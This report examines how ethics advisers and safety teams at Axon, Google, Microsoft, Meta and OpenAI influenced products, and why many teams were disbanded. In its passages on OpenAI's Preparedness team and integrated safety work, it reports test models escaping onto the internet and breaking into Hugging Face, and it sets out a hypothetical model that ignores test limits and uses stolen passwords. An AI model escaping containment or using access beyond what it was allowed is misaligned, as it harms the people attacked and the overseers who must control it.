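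The defense that executives weighed their ethicists' advice against other goals works much less well when they never heard the advice. An executive cannot claim to have weighed misinformation against growth on the responsible-AI team's advice if nobody asked that team about it. Google's demand for a retraction has a related problem, because the company tried to settle privately whether the paper was one-sided, using objections from people it would not name. Dean may have been right that it was, but publication would have let other scientists judge that.

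Outsiders could judge these decisions more fairly if companies recorded the ethicist's advice and the manager's reason for rejecting it. American hospitals usually note an ethics consultation in the patient's medical record, where other doctors can later see what the ethicist recommended. Most of the equivalent evidence from technology companies became public only because an employee leaked it or a court unsealed it.

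## Do outside advisory boards have more influence than employees?

Outside advisers have stopped at least one product that a company might otherwise have sold, but companies bypass them about as easily as they bypass their own staff. Advisers count as embedded ethicists because the company appoints them. Most have careers elsewhere and would keep their livelihood if an executive who disliked their advice ended the appointment, so they should find it easier than employees to be blunt. But they tend to know less than employees about the company's work. An ordinary advisory board meets a few times a year and depends on what the company shows it, although outside evaluators working inside AI laboratories can see a good deal.

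### Axon gives up facial recognition

Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon, and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board to advise on new products, though not to approve them.

*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (Axon AI Ethics Board, 2019) shows that the board's members had good terms for an advisory body. Axon picked the first members, who helped to choose later ones. Each could receive up to $15,000 a year. They had to keep quiet about products in development, but could speak freely about a technology once it was public. Axon also promised to involve them in new products at the earliest possible stage. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited still refused to join, partly because of the confidentiality agreements.

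In June 2019 Axon's advisory board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to use on body cameras. It wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and genders, and an open democratic process in any place that adopted the technology. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, announced that the company would follow the recommendation and not commercialise face matching on its cameras, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

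The case counts as "changed", on good evidence, because the board and the chief executive both credited the board's advice. Other pressures also favored the decision. San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition a month earlier, and California was considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras, which took effect the following year. Axon also seems to have given up only a possible product, not existing sales. But most of its customers faced no ban, so the board probably made a difference.

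The board wanted Axon to stop developing face-matching products, but Smith promised only that the company would not sell them and said research would continue. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* noted at the time that Axon had not ruled out using the technology later.

### The armed drones

Smith had long wanted to put a Taser on a drone. In a 2019 book, he imagined one stopping a gunman at a daycare centre. Axon first brought its ethics board a narrower idea called Project ION, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun.

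Axon's advisory board spent more than a year considering Taser drones. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reports that members with police experience recalled shootings in which such a weapon might have saved a life. The members quickly ruled out some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests. They also drafted safeguards for a trial: no drone could fire autonomously, officers would have to try to calm the situation first, and elected lawmakers would have to authorise its use. But Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said that some members could not trust all of the country's about 18,000 law enforcement agencies with the weapon, however well Axon designed it. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial.

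Gunmen then killed people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, nine days after the Uvalde shooting, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, guided by live surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Friedman told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board before announcing the plan, as its operating principles required.

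Nine of the twelve members resigned. The Policing Project, a centre that Friedman runs at New York University, published their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) on 6 June. In it they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the trial, so she cannot have been objecting to armed drones as such. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported the same day that Axon was pausing the project.

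Smith said he had meant to start a public conversation. He also regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman complained that the board never had a chance to explain its vote to Smith. Another meeting would have helped both of them, and there was plenty of time for one because the drone was years away on Axon's own timetable.

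Axon "overruled" the board on the drone and did "not consult" it about schools. The evidence is strong, because the members wrote their statement within days and Smith did not dispute the main facts. Axon's pause is best labelled "delayed", though "changed" will be more accurate if the company never sells an armed drone. In January 2023 Smith demonstrated new drone technology at a company conference and announced partnerships with drone makers, though Axon still described armed drones in schools as a distant idea. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for police and military use. Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that it had no armed drone for sale, and it is not known to have sold one since.

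### Facial recognition comes back

By then Axon had a new advisory body of academics and community leaders, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice-president led it, that it advised on only "a limited number of products per year", and that its website had no public reports or operating principles. The council still exists, and Axon's annual report *The big picture* (2026) describes it as giving the company's directors insight into responsible technology and helping with product reviews.

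In December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. The system compared faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people, most of whom police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk. Officers received no alerts during the trial, and trained staff checked possible matches afterwards. Corsight supplied the software, and a fault stopped the matching for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

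In an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. That may well be true, and the board had planned to revisit the question once the technology improved, so its 2019 advice was never a permanent ban. Friedman himself agreed that a pilot could be a good idea.

But Axon had not shown publicly that it met the board's conditions. It conceded that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, and Friedman called on it to publish its evaluations. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the plan in September without objecting, but the public learned of it only when the trial began. Alberta's privacy commissioner, who received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement, said the trial needed her approval. The police replied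 that they only had to submit the assessment.

The 2019 success therefore counts as partly "later reversed". Axon has tested face recognition on the public but isn't known to have released it for general sale. The commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), and the police had to report to their commission before going any further. When Axon (2026) announced its next camera in October, it promised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models but did not list face recognition as a feature.

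### Google's council lasted nine days

Google appointed an outside council and cancelled it before it could give any advice. Walker (2019) named eight members on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss subjects such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

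One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees demanded her removal in an open letter that described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports. More than 2,300 employees signed it, according to Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy*. Critics also worried about the defence industry's influence, and the council included the head of a company that worked on defence automation. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. On 4 April Google ended it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

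In this case the employees clearly had more influence than the outsiders, although they had asked Google to remove one member and it dropped all eight. Google could have defended James's appointment by arguing that a council should include people its staff disagree with, or replaced her with a less divisive conservative. Axon's board also faced an open letter, in 2018, and survived. That letter came from outside the company, and the board responded by recruiting more members and reprinting the letter in its first report. Google's council has no label on the outcome scale because it never advised on a decision.

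### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the council has eight members, who mostly study mental health, child development or how people use technology. Some had already advised the company informally on parental controls, including how to word the message that tells parents their teenager may be in distress. OpenAI keeps the final say, writing in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

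Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he had not warned his staff.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, known as "adult mode", in January 2026. The members reportedly all opposed it. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

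Figures supported the warning about minors. At one point OpenAI's age-detection system reportedly mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to erotic content, though many would never have looked for it. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that none could be foolproof.

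Altman argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults", and that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". Adults can easily find erotica elsewhere, and at launch the feature would have covered only text. These are fair answers to people who object to erotica in itself, but weaker answers to the council, whose members were worried about children and about users becoming attached to a chatbot.

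### The employee who objected too

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team, had raised similar concerns inside the company. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed adult mode. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

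OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. The company said it did so because she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and it denied that the dismissal was related to the concerns she had raised. She replied, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false."

No public evidence settles which account is right. The timing is suspicious, but an executive who opposes a product can also face an unrelated complaint. Like Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google, this dismissal has no label because OpenAI attributed it to the executive's conduct.

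The OpenAI case does illustrate how an employee's position differs from an outside adviser's. Beiermeister and the council objected to the same feature within weeks of each other, and neither persuaded OpenAI to drop it in January. She could speak about the quality of the safeguards from daily experience, while the council heard about the plan months after Altman announced it. But she lost her job, for whatever reason, while the council continued to advise OpenAI.

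### Why has adult mode not launched?

OpenAI missed its planned launch date for erotic content in ChatGPT more than once. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying that it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed. On 26 March The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that OpenAI had set no launch date. OpenAI is not known to have launched the feature since.

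OpenAI overruled the council in January and has since delayed adult mode, so the label for this case has changed from "overruled" to "delayed". It should become "changed" if the company abandons adult mode. The evidence for the delay is strong, but at least four things could have caused it.

Technical problems are the simplest explanation for the postponement in early March. Besides the age-detection errors, OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of abuse and anything involving children. Those problems alone could have justified the delay.

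Commercial priorities probably explain much of the timing. OpenAI closed its Sora video app the same week it shelved adult mode, so it was cutting back on side projects in general. Investors had also objected.

Lawsuits may have made the company more cautious, but the evidence is thin. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other families sued in November. Altman announced adult mode after the first suit, so it hadn't deterred him. The council's advice may have increased the legal risk, though, because a company that ignores a unanimous warning from its own experts will have a harder time in court if it is sued over the harm they predicted.

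The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI eventually gave. In March the company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Better age detection would not answer that question, so technical trouble can't have been the only reason. But OpenAI's own employees had also warned about compulsive use and about chats displacing real relationships. The council probably strengthened an objection already circulating inside the company. It is much less likely that its advice would have stopped a feature that worked well and that investors wanted.

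| Case | Outcome | Strength of evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon drops face recognition on body cameras, 2019 | Changed, then partly later reversed | Good: both sides agree | Tested in Edmonton from December 2025; no general sale known |
| Axon announces Taser drones, 2022 | Overruled; not consulted about schools; then delayed | Strong: statements from both sides at the time | No sale known |
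| Google's external council, 2019 | No label | Strong on why it ended | Ended after nine days |
| OpenAI plans adult mode, 2025–26 | Overruled, then delayed | Moderate on the advice, strong on the delay, weak on the cause | Not known to have launched |

### What publishing and resigning achieved

The right to publish was the most useful power Axon's board had. Its 2019 conditions were public, so journalists and former members could compare the Edmonton trial with them six years later. In January 2023, just as Smith was returning to the subject of armed drones, the former members also published their reasons for opposing them. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* made the deliberations public for the first time. The Markup found that the board's reports appeared to be gone from Axon's website, but the Policing Project had its own copies, so Axon could not erase the record.

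The mass resignation worked faster than the year of study and clear vote that had failed to hold Axon back. Axon paused the drones within four days of announcing them. Public criticism of the plan must have helped, but the resignations made it much harder for Smith to present the project as responsible. But the members could resign only once. Afterwards, they no longer saw what Axon was developing, and Friedman had to criticise the Edmonton trial from outside.

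Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's advisory board added to the company's embarrassment, but the members never acted together or held the discussions that Google had promised to summarise.

OpenAI has not announced that its council may publish its advice. The *Journal* reported the members' opposition about two months later, after OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and before it shelved the feature. That publicity may have contributed to the decision to shelve it. No member is known to have resigned in protest. It would have hurt OpenAI if all eight specialists had resigned over erotica and child safety, and threatening to do so might have had more effect than their advice did. By staying, though, they kept the chance to object if the company revives the plan. OpenAI's page listed only six members by June 2026, and it is unclear why.

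## Why were so many company ethics teams broken up, and what happened next?

Between September 2022 and February 2026, five technology companies closed or broke up eight of their ethics and safety teams. Twitter dismissed nearly everyone on its team. The other companies mostly moved people elsewhere and said the work would go on, which is hard to check from outside. Pressure to release AI products quickly fits more of the eight closures than any other explanation, but no single explanation fits them all.

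### The eight teams

The teams at Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Google dealt with harms from their companies' products. OpenAI's Superalignment team did technical research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

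OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it Superalignment's successor, and Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the team's focus as keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company created the team to promote the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which sounds more like advocacy among colleagues than research.

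| Team | Date and size | Place in the company | Company's reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022; about two dozen people | Product design | Little detail; Meta said it still supported the team's goals | Meta expected most staff to do similar work elsewhere but guaranteed no jobs |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022; all but one member dismissed | Engineering | Losses of over $4 million a day | No known successor |
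| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023; about seven people, down from 30 | Alongside product designers | Put more of the work in product teams | Product teams; a separate office kept the rules and reviews |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023; size not announced | AI division | Bring staff closer to products | Mostly the generative AI group |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024; a small team | Compliance office, under the head of global affairs | Extend the work across the company | Mostly the trust and safety group, which deals with abuse of Google's services |
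| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024; size not announced | Research | Integrate the work across research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024; size not announced | Policy research | Little detail; its leader had resigned | Other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026; six or seven people | Worked across the company | Routine reorganisation | Other teams, on similar work |

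Three of these closures came as a leader left. Google restructured its team in the same month that Jen Gennai stepped down as its leader. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after its co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and it absorbed AGI Readiness into other teams when Miles Brundage resigned. A team that depends on one well-known person may be easy to close once that person has gone. But the leaders may also have left because their teams were already losing support.

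### After the closures at Twitter, Meta and Google

Twitter's closure of its ethics team left the clearest gap. In October 2021, the team helped publish a study of how the company's feed treated politicians, which found that it amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Twitter, now called X, is not known to have published a comparable study since. It released much of the feed's code in March 2023, but outsiders can't tell from the code alone which posts people see.

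Meta continued to review its AI products after it broke up the Responsible AI team. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), a commentary from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, claims that these reviews became a rubber stamp, though this is an outsider's judgement about a foreign competitor. More concrete evidence came in August 2025, when Reuters revealed that an internal rulebook had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. Several departments had approved the rules, so Meta had a review process, but it failed badly. We can't tell whether the old team would have prevented this, because it could only advise.

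Google's reviews also continued, but the public now knows less about them, because Google is not known to have published a yearly count since it restructured the team. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. The restructuring probably doesn't explain this failure. The image generator came out within days of the restructuring, so most of the testing must have happened while the old team was still in place.

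### OpenAI's broken promise on computing power

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Lawfare points out that this was a serious commitment because computing is the company's main expense. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

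OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, so its four-year promise counts as "later reversed". The shortage in the first year did not strictly break that promise. The evidence is moderate, because the pledge and the closure are public but the best account of the shortage comes from a leader who had just quit over it.

Some of the team's members carried on, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on leave from a university. He wrote that OpenAI was splitting up the team and merging it into others. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he said he planned to spend his remaining months there trying to get watermarking released, a technique that hides a statistical signal in AI-written text so that software can recognise it later. OpenAI had a working version by that August but was still withholding it.

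Many other safety staff left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and that those focused on it were "being increasingly marginalized". Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and several people had resigned before the team closed. Still, his figures suggest that when a company says it has reassigned a team, some of the members may soon leave.

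### OpenAI's only ethicist leaves

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. In a memo about the change, seen by Wired reporter Zeff, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". That week the company launched GPT-5.6, although it acknowledged that the model misbehaved in worrying ways compared with earlier ones.

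Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left the same month. She had joined in August 2025 from Meta, where she was chief ethicist. At OpenAI she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, relays the Financial Times's report that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly. OpenAI replied that ethics does not belong to one person or team, because several research teams consider it while they build models.

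OpenAI did not announce her departure, according to The Free Press Journal (2026), and she is not known to have explained it. The Tencent commentary blames commercial pressure at both of her employers and claims that the break-up of Meta's Responsible AI team pushed her to OpenAI. The second claim is doubtful because she stayed at Meta for almost two years after the break-up. She did say in an interview in March that a single multi-billion-dollar company should not set the rules for a technology that affects billions of people, but someone can believe that and still work happily at such a company.

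The case has no label on the outcome scale because there is no public record of a decision that she changed or tried to change. Her departure may also have reduced oversight less than readers of the headlines might assume, because one ethicist in a company with thousands of employees can follow only a few projects, whatever her title. But OpenAI certainly lost the one person whose whole job was to raise ethical questions, and whom a worried engineer could therefore find without knowing the organisation well.

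### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The timing was alarming because, days before the reported closure, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

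An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original report and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. But according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by 18 August.

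In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate risks and the work continues, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. If the specialists share their results and produce one combined assessment, OpenAI is right to call them a team. The Financial Times's description is more accurate if each works inside a different group and only Jain sees everything. OpenAI is not known to have published enough about how they work to settle this.

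The arrangement was not entirely new. In spring 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that Sandhini Agarwal was in effect leading all the governance work, including judgements about which safeguards a model needed. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Agarwal also left in July 2026. Within a few weeks, OpenAI therefore lost several of the people who knew most about its safety work, whether or not it disbanded a team.

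The dispute has no label because nobody has shown that safety staff advised against the change. The change also can't explain the Hugging Face attack, which happened before it.

### Closer to the product, or less able to object?

Companies usually defend these changes by arguing that spreading ethics work among product teams brings it closer to important decisions. Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised "deeper integration" between safety and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. John Montgomery, the Microsoft vice-president who cut Ethics and Society, made much the same argument in 2022.

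This argument is good but incomplete. Suppose a team is building a voice assistant that stores every recording. An ethicist at the first design meeting can suggest deleting the recordings after a day, and the engineers can write the software that way from the start. A central reviewer who sees the assistant a week before launch would have to ask them to rebuild part of it, and their manager would have a much stronger reason to refuse. The ethicists who worked beside scientists and engineers had most of their successes at this early stage.

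Critics of OpenAI's merger reply that safety staff who report to research leaders have less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. If a safety specialist wants another month of tests on a model that the researchers need to finish, Glaese has to weigh the two responsibilities against each other. She may well do it fairly, and probably faster than separate heads of research and safety would. But two executives who disagreed would have to take the question to someone above them, while Glaese can settle it without anyone above her hearing of it.

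Spreading the work can also hide risks that arise only when problems combine. For example, one specialist might find that a model is fairly good at stealing passwords, and another that it sometimes ignores the limits of a test. Each might judge the problem tolerable, but someone who read both reports would see that the model might leave the test and use stolen passwords to break into another company. Constantin raised this objection to the Preparedness change, writing that no single team now "holds the whole picture". OpenAI's reply partly answers it, since all three research leaders report to Jain. But she also runs the rest of the company's safety work, so much depends on how closely she can read their findings.

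Most of the closed teams never had the power to refuse a plan, which weakens the objection that this power was lost. Meta's Responsible AI team and Microsoft's Ethics and Society team gave advice, and Superalignment did research. Google's Responsible Innovation team, whose reviews could end in a refusal, is the main exception. Companies can also place ethicists in product teams and keep a small central office to review the riskiest plans, just as a hospital can have an ethicist on the ward and a committee for the hardest disputes.

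Spreading ethics work across a company depends on staff who are willing to object to their own managers, and recent accounts from OpenAI are discouraging. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, arguing that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He did not think a new rule would fix this, and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

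Days later three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, revealed that OpenAI had fired them. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

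Neither side has released enough information to show who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, it is reasonable for the researchers to worry that the firings would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. Balesni had been working across the company on its commitment to keep AI models monitorable, which is the sort of work someone needs to do when a company spreads responsibility for ethics across its teams.

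### Layoffs, competition, conflict or politics?

General layoffs best explain the closure of Twitter's ethics team, but not fully. Elon Musk dismissed about half of the company's staff in November 2022, shortly after buying it, but the ethics team lost all but one of its members. If each person on a team of ten had an even chance of staying, nine or more would be dismissed only about once in a hundred times. Musk evidently thought the company could do without this kind of work.

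Microsoft's case is similar. It closed Ethics and Society while cutting 10,000 jobs, but those cuts were under 5 per cent of its workforce. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team two months before its first mass layoffs, when it was already trying to save money. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the changes at OpenAI, whose annualised revenue had reached about $40 billion by August 2026, up two-thirds since the end of 2025.

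Competition explains more. Montgomery's leaked remarks about the hurry to release OpenAI's models are the best evidence of why any of the teams was closed, because he was speaking privately to the people affected. Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff into its generative AI product group. In 2026 OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic's revenue and preparing to go public, and Chen's memo tied the merger of safety and research to faster releases. A company in a hurry can sincerely believe that integration makes its products safer, but that belief is also convenient, because a separate safety team can slow a launch.

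Conflict with management clearly mattered for Superalignment. Leike left in open disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, and Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. Later departures fit this explanation less well. The Free Press Journal linked Heidecke's exit to the restructuring, not to any stated disagreement, and Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, said there was no single reason for leaving. Axios's sources attributed that summer's wider executive turnover to strategy, and one called it an overdue removal of weak leaders. People who leave on good terms may have reasons to be polite, but that is not evidence of a hidden disagreement.

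Political climate is the weakest of these explanations. Seven of the eight closures came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and several came while the US government was asking companies to do more about AI safety. Musk's dislike of Twitter's earlier policies probably influenced what he cut, but that was one owner's politics, not the wider political climate. A change in public attention is more plausible, because a team created in response to a scandal is easier to cut once the scandal has faded. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic employees to build safeguards when they wanted to address harms from their platforms.

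Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went through the same layoffs and AI race as Ethics and Society but survived, so comparing the two helps test these explanations. Ethics and Society showed designers how to apply the office's rules, and its former members told Platformer that many product teams had not known how to do this on their own. Microsoft therefore closed the group that was already closest to its products, which is hard to reconcile with Montgomery's argument for moving ethics into product teams.

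The office has since grown busier, and Microsoft reported that the number of people working on responsible AI across the company rose from about 350 in 2023 to more than 400 in 2024. But the office has not prevented every bad launch. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that would regularly save pictures of a user's screen. Security researchers soon showed that an intruder could easily read the stored data. Microsoft then delayed the feature, added protection and made it optional. Outsiders deserve most of the credit for those changes.

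The office probably survived because other parts of Microsoft needed it. Staff have to report sensitive uses to it whether or not a product team wants help, and hospitals and governments that buy AI systems ask how the company checks them. Product teams could manage without Ethics and Society, at least until something went wrong. But Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team even though that team was also handling hundreds of reviews a year, which weakens this explanation. One difference is that Microsoft's president was personally involved in its programme, while Google's team had just lost its founder.

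## How do ethics staff say influence is won and lost?

Ethics staff at technology companies mostly say they win influence by presenting an ethical concern as a risk the company already worries about, such as a lawsuit, bad press or a faulty product. They tend to lose when acting on the concern would delay a launch and they can't present it as one of those risks. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous interviews, which are good evidence of how staff argue and how the work affects them, but weaker evidence of how often their arguments succeed.

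### What has improved since 2019

Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). They found that responsible-AI work has become more familiar and better organised. In the early studies, many developers did not think fairness had anything to do with their jobs, and those who tested for it often began after a public scandal or a casual conversation at work. Studies from about 2023 on describe specialist posts, in-house procedures for testing fairness, and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets.

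Some of this change may reflect whom researchers interviewed. Better evidence comes from the researcher Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and interviewed them again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, though a company can take ethics more seriously without giving its ethicists more power.

Support from management has improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Responsible-AI teams lack staff and often have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule and budget, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Start-ups find this work harder still. Formal algorithm review boards remain rare and often lack clear authority.

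Researchers have also done little to test what works. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. When an ethicist says that a certain argument persuades managers, researchers usually haven't compared those managers with others who heard a different argument or none.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they have some stake in showing that the field has made progress. Their findings on company support are unflattering, so that stake probably didn't distort the review much.

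### New procedures and unchanged products

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US companies. They asked separately whether these people had established new procedures and whether products had changed as a result.

Procedures were easier to change. At some companies, a responsible-AI review had become a normal part of releasing a product, alongside the privacy and security reviews. Other ethics staff had added fairness measures to their companies' software for A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. An engineer who tried a new way of ranking posts could then see in one place how it affected the business and different groups of users. One participant said that getting the measures included was different from getting people to act on them.

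Many participants did not know what happened after they handed over their findings, because the product team made the decision without them. One applied scientist, who joined a major project three months before launch, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

The same scientist described a partial success with a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system. The case counts as "narrowed", but the evidence is weak because a single anonymous account cannot be checked against the product.

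The procedures probably spread faster than the changes they were meant to produce because measuring a problem rarely disrupts anyone's plans, while fixing it may mean dropping a feature or delaying a launch. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that ethics teams count how often an update goes ahead despite breaching a fairness limit. That count would be a far better measure of their influence than the number of reviews they complete.

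### Finding a willing manager

Product managers decide what a product team works on and when, so ethics staff usually have to start with them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on ethics at technology companies. One would find out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting results to it. Another, whom the researchers call Ayesha, had to judge how often she could message an engineer without becoming a nuisance.

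This approach can work well, but it steers ethicists towards the teams that welcome them, which may not be the teams with the worst problems. Participants in both studies said they worked more with people who already cared about fairness and sometimes gave up on the rest. Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics staff who had never felt the need to consult the company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

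Relationships also take time to build and are easy to lose. Technology companies often rearrange their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months. An ethicist who has spent six months winning over a product manager may have to start again with a successor.

### Choosing an argument

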